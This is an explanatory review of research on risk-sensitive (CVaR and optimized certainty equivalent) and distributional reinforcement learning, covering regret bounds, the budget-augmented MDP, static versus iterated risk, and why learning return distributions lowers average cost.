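# Kaiwen Wang, Nathan Kallus and Wen Sun on risk-sensitive and distributional reinforcement learning

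## Returns, tail risk and the two questions the papers ask

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action, the agent sees what follows and receives a reward or penalty, and over many attempts it should learn to choose better, which usually means better on average. Since 2023, Kaiwen Wang, Nathan Kallus and Wen Sun, with various co-authors, have worked on two questions about this aim. The first is how fast an agent can learn when it should limit how bad its worst outcomes are instead of maximizing the average. The second is why, when the average is still the aim, agents that learn the whole probability distribution of their outcomes often do better than agents that learn only the average.

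All three authors give Cornell University as their affiliation. Wang and Kallus add Cornell Tech, the university's New York City campus, on the first paper below, and Netflix on the two papers from 2025. Their co-authors include researchers at Google Research, Harvard, Databricks and Netflix. The main papers are these:

- Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, work out how fast an agent can learn to protect its worst outcomes (International Conference on Machine Learning, ICML).
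- Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Being Distributional*, prove that learning distributions speeds up learning when the best achievable cost is small (Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, NeurIPS).
- Wang, Oertell and colleagues (2024), in *More Benefits of Being Distributional*, sharpen that result for outcomes that vary little.
- Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, retell both results as a matter of choosing the loss function, the formula that scores a prediction's error during training.
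- Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, extend the work on worst outcomes to a wider family of risk measures (ICML).
- Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, apply distribution learning to the later training stages of large language models.

### Decisions, returns and regret

The standard model of the agent's situation is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the reward and the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. An episode starts in some initial state and runs for a fixed number of steps, the horizon H.

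A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is Markovian if it depends only on the current state, and history-dependent if it also uses what happened earlier in the episode. For an agent that maximises its average reward, a classical result guarantees that some Markovian policy is as good as any other policy. This guarantee does not hold in general for an agent that guards against its worst outcomes, which is a large part of why that problem is harder.

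An MDP with one state and one step is a multi-armed bandit, in which the learner repeatedly picks one of A actions and observes a random reward. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a description of the current case, such as a customer's details, and then picks an action. Wang and his co-authors usually work out an argument in one of these one-step problems before extending it to the full MDP.

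The return is the total reward of one episode. It is random because both the MDP and the policy may involve chance. Most of the papers scale it to lie between 0 and 1, so that a long horizon alone does not inflate the results.

The papers use different sign conventions. Those on worst outcomes maximise reward, so the bad tail is the low end of the distribution. The small-loss, second-order and loss-function papers minimise cost, so "return" there can mean total cost, and the bad tail is the high end. The choice matters for the theory. Wang and colleagues point out in the loss-function paper that if the best achievable reward is zero, every policy is optimal and there is nothing to learn. A guarantee for the case where the best achievable cost is zero is not trivial, because a poor policy can still have a very high cost.

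Regret measures how well the agent does while it is learning. Let the agent play K episodes, with policy π₁ in the first, π₂ in the second and so on. Write V(π) for the average cost of a policy and V* for the lowest average cost that any policy achieves. The regret is then

Regret(K) = [V(π₁) − V*] + [V(π₂) − V*] + … + [V(π_K) − V*].

The important thing is how fast this sum grows with K, the number of episodes. If it grows like √K, then ignoring constants, the regret after 10,000 episodes is about 100. That is an average shortfall of 0.01 per episode, and halving that average takes four times as many episodes. If regret instead grows like the natural logarithm of K, it is about 9 after 10,000 episodes, an average shortfall of roughly 0.001.

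Some of the theorems concern a different task, in which the learner only has to produce one good policy at the end. These theorems give "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantees, meaning that with high probability the policy falls short of the best by at most a stated amount. Wang and colleagues describe this as the easier task, because the learner's mistakes during learning do not count against it.

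A regret bound is judged against a lower bound, which is a proof that every algorithm has at least a certain expected regret on some problem. For the ordinary bandit with A actions, that regret is of order √(AK). An algorithm is minimax-optimal if the regret it guarantees on every problem in the class matches the lower bound in all the quantities that describe the problem, up to logarithmic factors. Other theorists call this property "nearly minimax-optimal". It concerns only the hardest problems, so a minimax-optimal algorithm may still learn needlessly slowly on an easy one. Small-loss and second-order bounds address this gap.

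### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average return over the worst fraction τ of cases. The number τ, which lies between 0 and 1, is the risk tolerance. At τ = 1 the worst fraction is everything and CVaR is the ordinary mean; as τ approaches 0, CVaR approaches the worst possible return. For a random return X, where higher is better, the definition is

CVaR_τ(X) = max over b of { b − E[(b − X)⁺] / τ }.

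Here E is the expected value, and (b − X)⁺ is the amount by which the return X falls below b, or zero if it does not.

The formula agrees with the description in words. Raising b by a small amount adds that amount through the first term and subtracts, through the second, the same amount multiplied by the probability that X lies below b, divided by τ. So raising b increases the expression as long as less than a fraction τ of the cases lies below it. The best b is therefore the τ-quantile, the level that cuts off the worst fraction τ, and at that level the expression equals the average of the cases cut off.

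Take a gamble that returns 0 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise. Its mean is 0.95. At τ = 0.1 the worst tenth of cases consists of the 5 per cent that return 0 and another 5 per cent that return 1, so the CVaR is 0.5. The formula gives the same answer. For b between 0 and 1 the expected shortfall is 0.05b, the expression becomes b − 0.05b/0.1 = 0.5b, and its maximum, at b = 1, is 0.5. (Above 1 the expression falls again.)

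An option that returns 0.8 for certain has a mean and a CVaR of 0.8, so it is worse than the gamble on average but better in the tail. Which one an agent should prefer depends on τ. The gamble's CVaR is 1 − 0.05/τ for any τ of at least 0.05, so the two options tie at τ = 0.25, and a more cautious agent, with a smaller τ, takes the sure 0.8.

The example also shows why the papers use the formula instead of simply averaging all returns at or below the quantile. The simpler method works for continuous distributions. Here, though, the 0.1-quantile is 1 and every return is at or below 1, so the method gives 0.95, which is the mean of all returns and takes no account of risk. The formula also has an advantage for learning, because once b is fixed, it leaves an ordinary expected value, which reinforcement learning already has good tools for.

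In these papers the CVaR applies to the return of the whole episode. Other researchers use a different objective, applying a risk measure afresh at every step. In the 2025 paper on risk measures, Wang and colleagues argue that this can be too cautious in some problems and too bold in others. Regret is defined as usual, but with each policy's CVaR in place of its average return, so it is the sum of the policies' shortfalls from the best achievable CVaR. In the 2023 paper Wang and colleagues write that low regret of this kind "guarantees safe exploration". That is true of the total over many episodes, but a low total can still include a few early policies with a very bad tail.

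In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues name recommendations, robotics, healthcare and education as uses of reinforcement learning, and describe CVaR as attractive where safety is critical. They base this partly on a 2015 result by Yinlam Chow and co-authors that a policy's CVaR equals its average return when an adversary may distort the transition probabilities within certain limits. Optimizing CVaR therefore also protects against some errors in the model of the world. In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues add that people often don't follow the average when choosing between risky options, and they mention the treatment of sepsis, where the reward is the patient's status at discharge. For future work they suggest robotics, fine-tuning language models and "risk-sensitive pluralistic alignment", which means fitting AI systems to people who differ in their values and in the risks they accept.

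### Learning the distribution and acting on its mean

Much of modern reinforcement learning is a form of regression. The agent learns to predict, for each state and action, the average return that will follow, and then takes the action with the best prediction. The best-known example is the deep Q-network, or DQN, a neural network that DeepMind trained to play Atari video games. Since nobody hands the agent the true averages, it builds its own targets from Bellman's equation,

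Q(x, a) = E[R] + γ E[Q(X′, A′)].

In words, the value Q of taking action a in state x is the expected immediate reward R plus a discount factor γ times the expected value of the next state X′ and action A′. DQN trains its network to minimise the squared difference between the two sides of this equation.

Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, removed the averaging. They wrote Z(x, a) for the random return itself and replaced Bellman's equation by

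Z(x, a) = R + γ Z(X′, A′),

where the equals sign means that both sides have the same probability distribution. The idea is almost as old as Bellman's equation, and operations researchers studied it in the 1970s and 1980s. But in reinforcement learning it had served special purposes, risk-averse behaviour among them. Bellemare and his co-authors proposed it as a general method, including for agents with no interest in risk.

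Their algorithm, C51, fixes 51 possible values of the return, evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and has the network output a probability for each. After every observed step, it takes the predicted distribution for the next state, multiplies its values by γ, adds the reward, and spreads the probabilities over the nearest of the 51 fixed values. It then trains the network towards this target with the cross-entropy loss, a standard loss for predicted probabilities. When choosing an action, C51 uses the distributions only to compute each action's mean and, apart from occasional random moves, picks the action with the highest mean.

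Across 57 Atari games, C51 reached a median score of 178 per cent of a human baseline, against 79 per cent for DQN. C51 uses the same network design as DQN with a different output and loss. The mean scores were 701 and 228 per cent, but a few games with very high scores dominate the means, and an erratum lowered C51's mean from 1010 per cent because of a single game. The strongest earlier agent in the comparison, which combined two other improvements to DQN, had a median of 172 per cent, so only the improvement over plain DQN is clear. Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, soon did better than C51 with a version that learns the quantiles of the return.

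This success is puzzling because an agent that acts only on the mean could estimate it directly by regression, with less work than learning the whole distribution. Bellemare and colleagues called the difference in performance surprising and listed possible reasons, including that the loss is easy to minimise and that the probabilities act as a rich set of auxiliary predictions. These extra targets would make the network represent more about its situation than it needs to predict the average.

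In *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019) gave the same stream of experience to two learners, one that tracks average returns and one that tracks distributions of returns. For several natural update rules, the mean of the learned distribution always equals the learned average, provided the learner stores a separate entry for every state and action or uses a linear function of fixed features. The two learners then also choose the same actions, so in those settings learning the distribution neither makes the estimates more stable nor improves the choices.

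Their experiments were consistent with this. With fixed features, DQN's update learned faster than the distributional ones on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a double pendulum. With a small neural network instead, C51 generally outperformed DQN, although both reached the same final performance. A distributional variant without C51's softmax output, the layer that turns network outputs into probabilities, did worse, so learning a distribution was not enough on its own. Lyle and her co-authors concluded that the benefit comes mainly from better learning in the earlier layers of deep networks, together with the softmax.

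In the small-loss paper, Wang and colleagues cite Lyle and colleagues' work as evidence that the extra targets improve the network's internal representations. This slightly overstates the finding, since Lyle and colleagues said they had largely left open the role of auxiliary tasks. In any case, an explanation about neural networks does not settle whether learning distributions can provably give better results from limited data. Earlier proofs that distributional algorithms converge do not settle it either, because they describe long-run behavior and ordinary algorithms converge too. The equivalence results cover only particular update rules, so learners that fit distributions with a different loss or explore differently could still have an advantage. Wang and colleagues look for an advantage in such learners.

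### Two changes that are easy to confuse

Risk-sensitive and distributional reinforcement learning are easy to confuse because both involve the distribution of returns. Risk-sensitive work studies the worst outcomes, so it changes the objective from the mean to the tail. Distributional methods such as C51 learn the whole distribution of returns but still aim to maximize the mean. In the small-loss paper, Wang and colleagues call their subject "orthogonal" to risk-sensitive reinforcement learning.

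An agent of the C51 type may learn perfectly that the gamble above returns 0 in one case out of twenty, but it still prefers the gamble to the sure 0.8 because it compares only means, and the gamble's mean is 0.95. An agent that maximises CVaR at τ = 0.1 takes the sure 0.8. That agent does not have to learn a distribution, because for a fixed b its objective is an expected value that ordinary regression can estimate. The methods in the 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues work with or without distributional learning. A theorem that distributional learning lowers average cost is therefore no evidence that the agent avoids disasters, and a theorem about CVaR does not explain C51's scores on Atari games.

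## Theorems on learning to protect the worst outcomes

In their 2023 paper, Wang and colleagues begin with a lower bound that limits how fast any agent can learn when only its worst outcomes count. They prove it first for bandits, where the reason for the limit is easiest to see, and then extend it to MDPs.

### The price of a small risk tolerance

In a simple example, a bandit has two arms. The first gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.96, and otherwise the reward is 0. At τ = 0.05, the worst 5 per cent of the first arm's outcomes are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. The second arm gives 0 in only 4 per cent of cases, so a fifth of its worst 5 per cent are ones and its CVaR is 0.2. Each pull of the first arm loses 0.01 for an agent that maximises the mean and 0.2 for an agent that maximises CVaR. Yet both agents receive the same rewards and need on the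 order of a thousand pulls to tell the arms apart.

The general rate follows from the same construction. If two arms give a reward of 1 with probabilities 1 − τ and 1 − τ + ε, their CVaRs differ by ε/τ, and a learner needs about τ/ε² pulls to distinguish them. With A arms and K episodes, it has about K/A pulls for each arm, so the hardest gap is the one it just fails to detect, ε ≈ √(τA/K). Losing ε/τ in most of the K episodes adds up to a regret of about √(AK/τ). The exact theorem states that for τ below 1/2 and K at least √((A − 1)/(8τ)), any algorithm has an expected regret of at least √((A − 1)K/τ)/(24e) on some problem, where e is about 2.718. The ordinary bandit has the same rate without τ, so at τ = 0.05 the learner needs about 20 times as many episodes to reach the same average regret per episode.

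For an MDP with S states, the bound becomes √(SAK/τ). The proof uses a tree in which every sequence of actions ends in a different final state and only the last step gives a reward, so the MDP is equivalent to a large bandit problem. The horizon H does not appear in the bound because the returns lie between 0 and 1.

Wang, Kallus and Sun's bandit algorithm, Bernstein-UCB, matches the lower bound. For each arm and each threshold b, it uses past pulls to estimate the average shortfall (b − R)⁺ of the reward R, then subtracts a bonus. Underestimating the shortfall means overestimating the CVaR, so the algorithm is optimistic in the usual sense. It pulls the arm with the highest estimated CVaR. After N pulls of an arm, the bonus is √(2τℓ/N) + ℓ/N, where ℓ is a logarithmic factor.

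The τ under the root matters most. At the best threshold, the τ-quantile, a reward falls below the threshold at most a fraction τ of the time, so the variance of the shortfall is at most τ. Bernstein's inequality, which uses the variance, then bounds the estimation error by about √(τ/N). Since the CVaR formula divides the shortfall by τ, the error in the CVaR is about 1/√(τN). Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance, would give 1/(τ√N). An algorithm that Alex Tamkin and co-authors proposed in 2019 reaches the same rate as Bernstein-UCB, but only for continuously distributed rewards, which excludes the arms in the lower bound because their rewards are 0 or 1.

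### Why the agent needs a memory

In the 2025 paper, Wang and colleagues use a two-step problem to show what changes when decisions are sequential. The first step gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the agent does. At the second step, the agent chooses between a certain reward of 0.5 and a gamble that yields 1.5 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise.

| Choice at the second step | Total return (probability) | CVaR at τ = 0.25 |
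|---|---|---|
| Always gamble | 0 (1/8), 1 (1/8), 1.5 (3/8), 2.5 (3/8) | 0.5 |
| Always take the sure 0.5 | 0.5 (1/2), 1.5 (1/2) | 0.5 |
| Gamble only after a first reward of 0 | 0 (1/8), 1.5 (7/8) | 0.75 |

A Markovian policy cannot react to the first reward, because the state at the second step is the same either way. It gets 0.5 at best, even if it randomises between the two actions. The best policy chooses the second action based on the first reward. After a reward of 1, it takes the sure 0.5, which already brings the total to 1.5. After a reward of 0, it takes the gamble, because the sure 0.5 would leave the agent in the bad tail.

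A policy that depends on the whole history would be hopeless to compute for long episodes. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, showed that one extra number is enough. Because the CVaR formula is itself a maximum over b, the search for the best policy can go inside it:

best CVaR = max over b of { b − (1/τ) × the smallest achievable E[(b − return)⁺] }.

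For a fixed b, the inner problem is an ordinary one. The agent starts with a budget of b, subtracts each reward it receives, and incurs a final penalty equal to the remaining budget if that is positive. In the augmented MDP, whose state is the original state paired with the remaining budget, some Markovian policy is optimal, and dynamic programming finds it by working backwards from the last step.

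In the two-step problem the right starting budget is 1.5. After a first reward of 1, the remaining budget is 0.5, and the sure option leaves no shortfall, while the gamble leaves an expected shortfall of 0.125. After a first reward of 0, the budget is still 1.5, and the gamble's expected shortfall is 0.375, compared with 1 for the sure option. Choosing the option with the smaller shortfall in each case gives an average of 0.1875, and 1.5 − 0.1875/0.25 = 0.75, as in the table.

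Yinlam Chow and co-authors had suggested a different extra number in 2015, the risk level that applies from the current step on. Their method does not always converge to a globally optimal policy, although the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues says it does. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives an MDP in which the method predicts a CVaR of 100 but picks an action whose true CVaR is 0, and shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) adds an MDP in which the same state and current risk level would require three different actions, depending on the risk level at the start. The theorems below rely on the budget method, which does not have this defect.

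### CVaR-UCBVI

The dynamic programme above assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities. CVaR-UCBVI learns them. It extends UCBVI (upper confidence bound value iteration), a 2017 algorithm that is minimax-optimal for average returns, and repeats four steps in every episode:

1. Count how often each state and action has led to each next state, and estimate the transition probabilities from the counts.
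2. Work backwards from the last step. For every state, budget and action, compute the expected final shortfall under the estimated probabilities, subtract a bonus that shrinks with the number of visits to that state and action, and select the action with the lowest result.
3. Choose the starting budget b that maximises b − V̂(b)/τ, where V̂(b) is the estimated shortfall from the initial state.
4. Play the episode with the selected actions, subtracting each reward from the budget.

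Wang and colleagues assume that the agent knows the reward distributions. It therefore knows how the budget will move and never has to explore different budgets for their own sake. With a Hoeffding bonus, which depends only on the number of visits, the regret is of order √(SAHK)/τ. A Bernstein bonus, which uses the estimated variance of what follows, removes the factor √H and reduces the regret to order √(SAK)/τ. This works because, by the law of total variance, the uncertainties of the H separate steps add up to the variance of the final shortfall, and this variance is at most 1.

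Bastani, Shen and colleagues (2022) proved the first regret bound for CVaR in *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm uses a cruder form of optimism, shifting probability from uncertain transitions to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their bound is √(S³AHK)/τ, which is larger than CVaR-UCBVI's by a factor of S√H, or about 22 for 10 states and 5 steps. The comparison slightly favors CVaR-UCBVI because Bastani and colleagues also estimate the reward distributions, which they say accounts for a factor of √S, and their theorem covers a wider class of risk measures.

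### Removing the density condition

The rate √(SAK)/τ was still larger than the lower bound √(SAK/τ) by a factor of 1/√τ, about 4.5 at τ = 0.05. This factor comes from bounding the variance of the final shortfall by 1. As in the bandit, the variance should be about τ if the chosen budget is close to the τ-quantile of the return. But the algorithm chooses its budget from estimates, so the budget is not guaranteed to be near the true quantile.

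Wang and colleagues closed the gap in 2023 by assuming that the return of every policy has a probability density above some positive minimum. Under this assumption, the CVaR objective is curved around its peak, so a budget that scores almost as well as the best one must also lie close to it. Without such a condition, even unlimited data may not reveal the quantile. The 0.5-quantile of a fair coin that pays 0 or 1 is 0, but by symmetry the median of any odd number of tosses is 1 half the time. The condition rules out every problem with discrete returns, including the 0-or-1 problems used to prove the lower bound. Wang and colleagues left open whether a proof could avoid identifying the quantile.

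Chen (2026), in *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI*, proves the sharper rate for the same algorithm without the density condition, and the new step in the proof takes only a few lines. Rewards are never negative, so a starting budget of 0 produces no shortfall and its score, b − V̂(b)/τ, is 0. The algorithm picks the budget with the highest score, so the chosen budget scores at least 0. Its estimated shortfall V̂(b) is therefore at most τb, which is at most τ. The true expected shortfall exceeds the estimate by no more than the estimation error. Because the shortfall lies between 0 and 1, its square is never larger than the shortfall itself, so its variance is at most its mean. The variance is therefore at most τ plus an error that shrinks with experience, wherever the quantile lies.

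The argument works because it bounds the size of the shortfall rather than its probability. Many returns may land exactly on the threshold, but their shortfall is zero. Chen illustrates this with a return that is 0 with probability τ and otherwise 1. Every budget from 0 to 1 then gives the same score, so there is no unique best budget, but the variance of the shortfall is still below τ.

This settles the leading term of the regret, but the full bound, without constants and logarithms, is

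√(SAK/τ) + (SAH·K^(1/4) + S²AH)/τ.

The last two terms still contain 1/τ. They fall below the first only when K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/τ² and S³AH²/τ. For a small problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 5 steps and τ = 0.05, that takes roughly 400 million episodes, and the constants in the proof make the number much larger. The theorem therefore establishes the optimal long-run rate but provides little information about the algorithm's performance after a few thousand episodes.

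Computation is also difficult because the budget is a continuous number, so a practical version rounds rewards to a grid with spacing η. Rounding adds at most KHη/τ to the regret, and the running time grows like K/η². In 2023 Wang and colleagues proposed η = 1/√K, but the bound on the added regret is then H√K/τ, which grows as fast as the leading term. A spacing of 1/K makes the added regret negligible, but the running time then grows like K³. The results also apply only to known reward distributions and state spaces small enough to list in a table.

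### From CVaR to other risk measures

The 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues goes beyond such small problems by reusing ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms instead of designing new ones. It covers all optimized certainty equivalents (OCEs), risk measures of the form

OCE(X) = max over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a utility function. Setting u(t) = t/τ for negative t and 0 otherwise gives CVaR. An exponential u gives the entropic risk, and a quadratic one, flattened beyond its peak, gives the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The family also includes weighted averages of the mean and the CVaR, which the authors consider perhaps more relevant in practice.

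The budget works as before, except that the final reward is now the utility of the return minus the starting budget. For the right starting budget, a policy that maximises the average reward in this augmented MDP also maximises the OCE in the original MDP. It is therefore enough to run an ordinary algorithm in the augmented MDP and choose the starting budget well.

In the optimistic version, the ordinary algorithm must supply a value estimate that is not too low for every starting budget b. The agent adds b to the estimate, picks the budget with the highest sum and plays. That sum is at least the best achievable OCE, so the agent's loss in an episode is at most the gap between the estimated and true value of the policy it played. The total OCE regret over all episodes is at most the ordinary algorithm's regret times a factor for the scale of the utility. This factor is 1 for the mean, 1/τ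 for CVaR and 1 + c for the mean minus c times the variance.

Each algorithm that meets the condition yields its own guarantee. UCBVI gives a bound of √(SAHK) times the factor in small MDPs. GOLF gives the first risk-sensitive bound for MDPs whose observations mix a few states that the agent can influence with any amount of background that it cannot, but GOLF is too slow to run in practice.

For CVaR, this general argument yields only the slower rate in τ. To reach 1/√τ, the ordinary algorithm needs regret that shrinks with the variance of the return, the kind of second-order bound that Wang, Kallus and Sun's distributional papers prove. The 2025 proof of the sharper rate again assumed a density, and Chen shows that the budget-0 argument removes the assumption here too.

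The policy-gradient version works with methods such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), which improve a policy by small steps and are standard with neural networks. These methods do not direct the agent to unfamiliar situations, so it has to practise from every relevant starting budget. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the total return takes only finitely many values and draw the starting budget uniformly from these. They prove that the policies approach the best OCE at a known rate, whereas earlier theorems for gradient methods guaranteed only eventual convergence or a local optimum. They also prove that a certain lower bound on the policy's OCE can fall from one round to the next by at most the error in the value estimates times the number of possible returns, though the OCE itself may fall by more.

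The result for GOLF also relies on discrete returns. This assumption suits the authors' sepsis example, but the policy-gradient bound grows in proportion to the number of possible returns, so rounding a continuous reward to a fine grid weakens the bound. Discrete returns are also the opposite of what the density condition requires, so before Chen's result, no single problem could satisfy the assumptions of both the sharp CVaR theorem and the policy-gradient theorem.

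A practical weakness of all these methods is that the augmented MDP gives its whole reward at the last step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) shows that static CVaR does not require this, and reformulates the objective exactly so that the reward signal is spread over the episode. The experiments cover only small, tabular problems.

*On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) proves that, apart from the mean, an OCE can be learned with a guaranteed number of samples exactly when its utility is finite everywhere. The worst possible outcome, which is the limit of CVaR as τ approaches 0, does not meet this condition. An action that always succeeds and one that fails once in a billion tries have very different worst cases, but telling them apart would take an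 unreasonable amount of data. The main results concern risk applied at every step, but Mortensen and Talebi note that the impossibility extends to the risk of the whole return.

### Risk of the whole episode or risk at every step

All the guarantees by Wang and his co-authors concern static risk, which applies a risk measure once, to the total return. Iterated risk instead applies the measure at each step to the return still to come. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du et al., 2022) proves upper and lower regret bounds for iterated CVaR that nearly match in their dependence on the number of episodes. *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Xu, Gao and He, 2023) extends the approach to other OCEs.

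Their case for iterated risk is partly technical, since it has a Bellman equation and an optimal Markovian policy and needs no budget. It is also time-consistent, meaning that the agent never has reason to abandon its plan halfway. Static CVaR is not, as the two-step problem shows. After a first reward of 0, the optimal plan is to gamble. But an agent that then recomputed its CVaR for the second step alone would find that the gamble has a CVaR of 0 and the sure option 0.5, and would switch to the sure option. An agent with iterated CVaR takes the sure 0.5 in both cases. Its static CVaR is only 0.5, but its return never falls below 0.5, whereas the static optimum returns 0 one time in eight.

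The choice between static and iterated risk matters for safety. Mortensen and Talebi observe that static risk may let an agent enter high-risk states as long as the episode as a whole stays within bounds, and that this can be unacceptable. They add that iterated risk can be too cautious, and Xu and colleagues expect it to lead to more conservative actions.

Wang and colleagues reply that iterated risk can also allow too much risk and that its nested form is hard to interpret, while the average of the worst quarter of episodes is easy to understand. They regard the two as separate objectives and leave the choice to the user. Bäuerle and Ott partly address consistency. If the decision-maker fixes the threshold b instead of τ and tracks the remaining budget, the original plan stays optimal at every step. The agent in the example still has a budget of 1.5 after its bad start, and with that budget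 the gamble remains the better choice.

Neither iterated nor static CVaR clearly takes less data to learn. Mortensen and Talebi report that the samples needed for iterated CVaR must grow like 1/τ², whereas the episodes needed for static CVaR grow like 1/τ. The settings differ, since their learner can query a simulator at any state. The 1/τ² rate is also hard to reconcile with an inequality in the 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues, which implies that about 1/(τε²) samples suffice to estimate a single CVaR to a small error ε. Errors at successive steps should multiply that number of samples by a factor that depends on the horizon but not on τ.

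An agent should not mix static and iterated CVaR by accident. A common method learns the distribution of the remaining return and picks the action with the best CVaR at each step. Lim and Malik (2022) showed in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies* that this can converge to a policy that is optimal for neither objective.

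## Theorems on why learning the whole distribution lowers average cost

When an agent acts only on the means of the distributions it learns, learning the distributions can help only by making those means more accurate. Wang, Kallus and Sun prove that this happens in problems where the best policy has a very low cost and in problems where costs hardly vary from one episode to the next.

### Faster rates on easy problems

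In the small-loss paper, Wang and colleagues prove that the regret of a distributional algorithm over K episodes grows like √(K·V*) plus a term logarithmic in K, where V* is the best achievable average cost on a scale from 0 to 1. This rate is never worse than the standard √K, and it is much better when V* is close to zero. In the second-order paper, Wang and colleagues replace K·V* with the sum of the variances of the return over the K episodes.

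The table gives the leading terms for K = 10,000, without constants.

| Problem | Standard, √K | Small-loss, √(K·V*) | Second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| V* = 0.01 | 100 | 10 | about 10 or less |
| V* = 0.5, no randomness | 100 | 71 | 0, leaving only the logarithmic term |

The second problem could be a choice between routes whose travel times never change. Even the best route takes a long time, so the small-loss bound offers little improvement, but the variance is zero.

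### From distributions to means

Both results come from an inequality about two distributions of cost, f and g. Their triangular discrimination is

D(f, g) = sum over all costs y of (f(y) − g(y))² / (f(y) + g(y)).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap. The inequality is

|mean of f − mean of g| ≤ √((mean of f + mean of g) × D(f, g)).

The proof starts from the gap between the means, which is the sum of y·(f(y) − g(y)). Multiplying and dividing each term by √(f(y) + g(y)) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the gap is at most √D times the square root of the sum of y²·(f(y) + g(y)). Since y lies between 0 and 1, y² is at most y, so that square root is at most the square root of the sum of the two means.

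Suppose two coins have a cost of 1 with probabilities 0.01 and 0.03, and a cost of 0 otherwise. Their means differ by 0.02, D is 0.0102, and the inequality gives a bound of 0.0202, which is almost exact. Coins with probabilities 0.49 and 0.51 have the same difference in means, but their D is only 0.0008. A learner needs roughly 1/D observations to tell two distributions apart, so it needs about one-thirteenth as many for the first pair. The squared difference between the means is 0.0004 for both pairs, which is why a learner that uses only squared differences can miss this advantage.

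Maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) picks the distribution that makes the observed data most probable. After n observations, the average D between the fitted and true distributions is at most about the logarithm of the number of candidate models, divided by n. The error in the mean is then about √(mean/n) instead of √(1/n).

To get from this error to the regret, suppose the agent is optimistic. As with the optimistic method for risk measures, its loss in an episode is then at most the gap between the true and the estimated cost of the policy it plays. Adding up the gaps gives, without constants,

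Regret ≤ √(c × total average cost of the policies played),

where c measures the complexity of the models and includes the logarithms. But the total cost of the policies played is K·V* plus the regret itself. Solving for the regret gives at most √(c·K·V*) + c, which is the small-loss bound.

The second-order version needs one more idea. Subtracting the same constant from every cost does not change the gap between the means, so Wang and colleagues subtract the midpoint of the two means before applying Cauchy–Schwarz. The first factor then measures how far costs spread and not how large they are. When D is at most 1/2, the result is

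|mean of f − mean of g| ≤ 2√((variance of f + variance of g) × D(f, g)).

For larger D the inequality needs an extra multiple of D, which ends up in the logarithmic term.

This result implies the small-loss bound because the variance of a cost between 0 and 1 is at most its mean, which Chen also used for the shortfall. Replacing each variance with its mean and solving for the regret as before gives √(K·V*), with somewhat larger constants.

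Learning the distribution helps even when nothing is random, because the agent does not know this in advance. An optimistic agent with the squared loss keeps every model whose total squared error is within a fixed margin of the best, and it has to set that margin for the noisiest possible costs. A model that is wrong by 0.01 adds 0.0001 to its total squared error per observation, so with a margin of 1 the agent keeps it for 10,000 observations even if the cost never varies. An agent that compares probabilities can drop the model much sooner, because the model gives too little probability to a cost that keeps recurring.

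### Four algorithms

DistCB and DistUCB are for contextual bandits. DistCB fits a cost distribution for each action by MLE and computes the means. It usually plays the action b with the lowest mean, but plays each other action a with probability

m(b) / (A·m(b) + γ·(m(a) − m(b))),

where m is the estimated mean, A the number of actions and γ a parameter. This rule explores less when the best action already looks cheap. With ten actions and γ = 100, an action that looks 0.19 worse than the best gets a probability of 2 per cent if the best costs 0.5, but only 0.05 per cent if the best costs 0.01. The rule comes from FastCB, an earlier algorithm that Foster and Krishnamurthy (2021), in *Efficient First-Order Contextual Bandits*, designed for small losses.

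DistUCB keeps all distributions whose likelihood is close to the best. It finds the lowest mean cost these distributions give for each action, then plays the action for which this value is smallest. Its regret is also logarithmic if the gap between the best action and every other is large compared with the standard deviation of the cost. However, its regret bound contains the eluder dimension, which is roughly the number of times a model can fit all earlier data and still be wrong about the next case. For some model classes, this number grows in proportion to the number of models.

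O-DISCO extends DistUCB's approach to MDPs. Each of its models gives a distribution of the remaining cost at every step. To test a model, O-DISCO adds each observed cost to a random draw from the model's distribution for the next step, then checks whether the model's distribution for the current step fits the sums. Among the models that pass, it picks the one with the lowest mean cost from the initial state and plays the best policy under that model.

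P-DISCO learns from a fixed dataset and cannot explore, so it is pessimistic. For each policy, it finds the models that fit the data and takes the highest mean cost among them. It then returns the policy with the lowest such cost.

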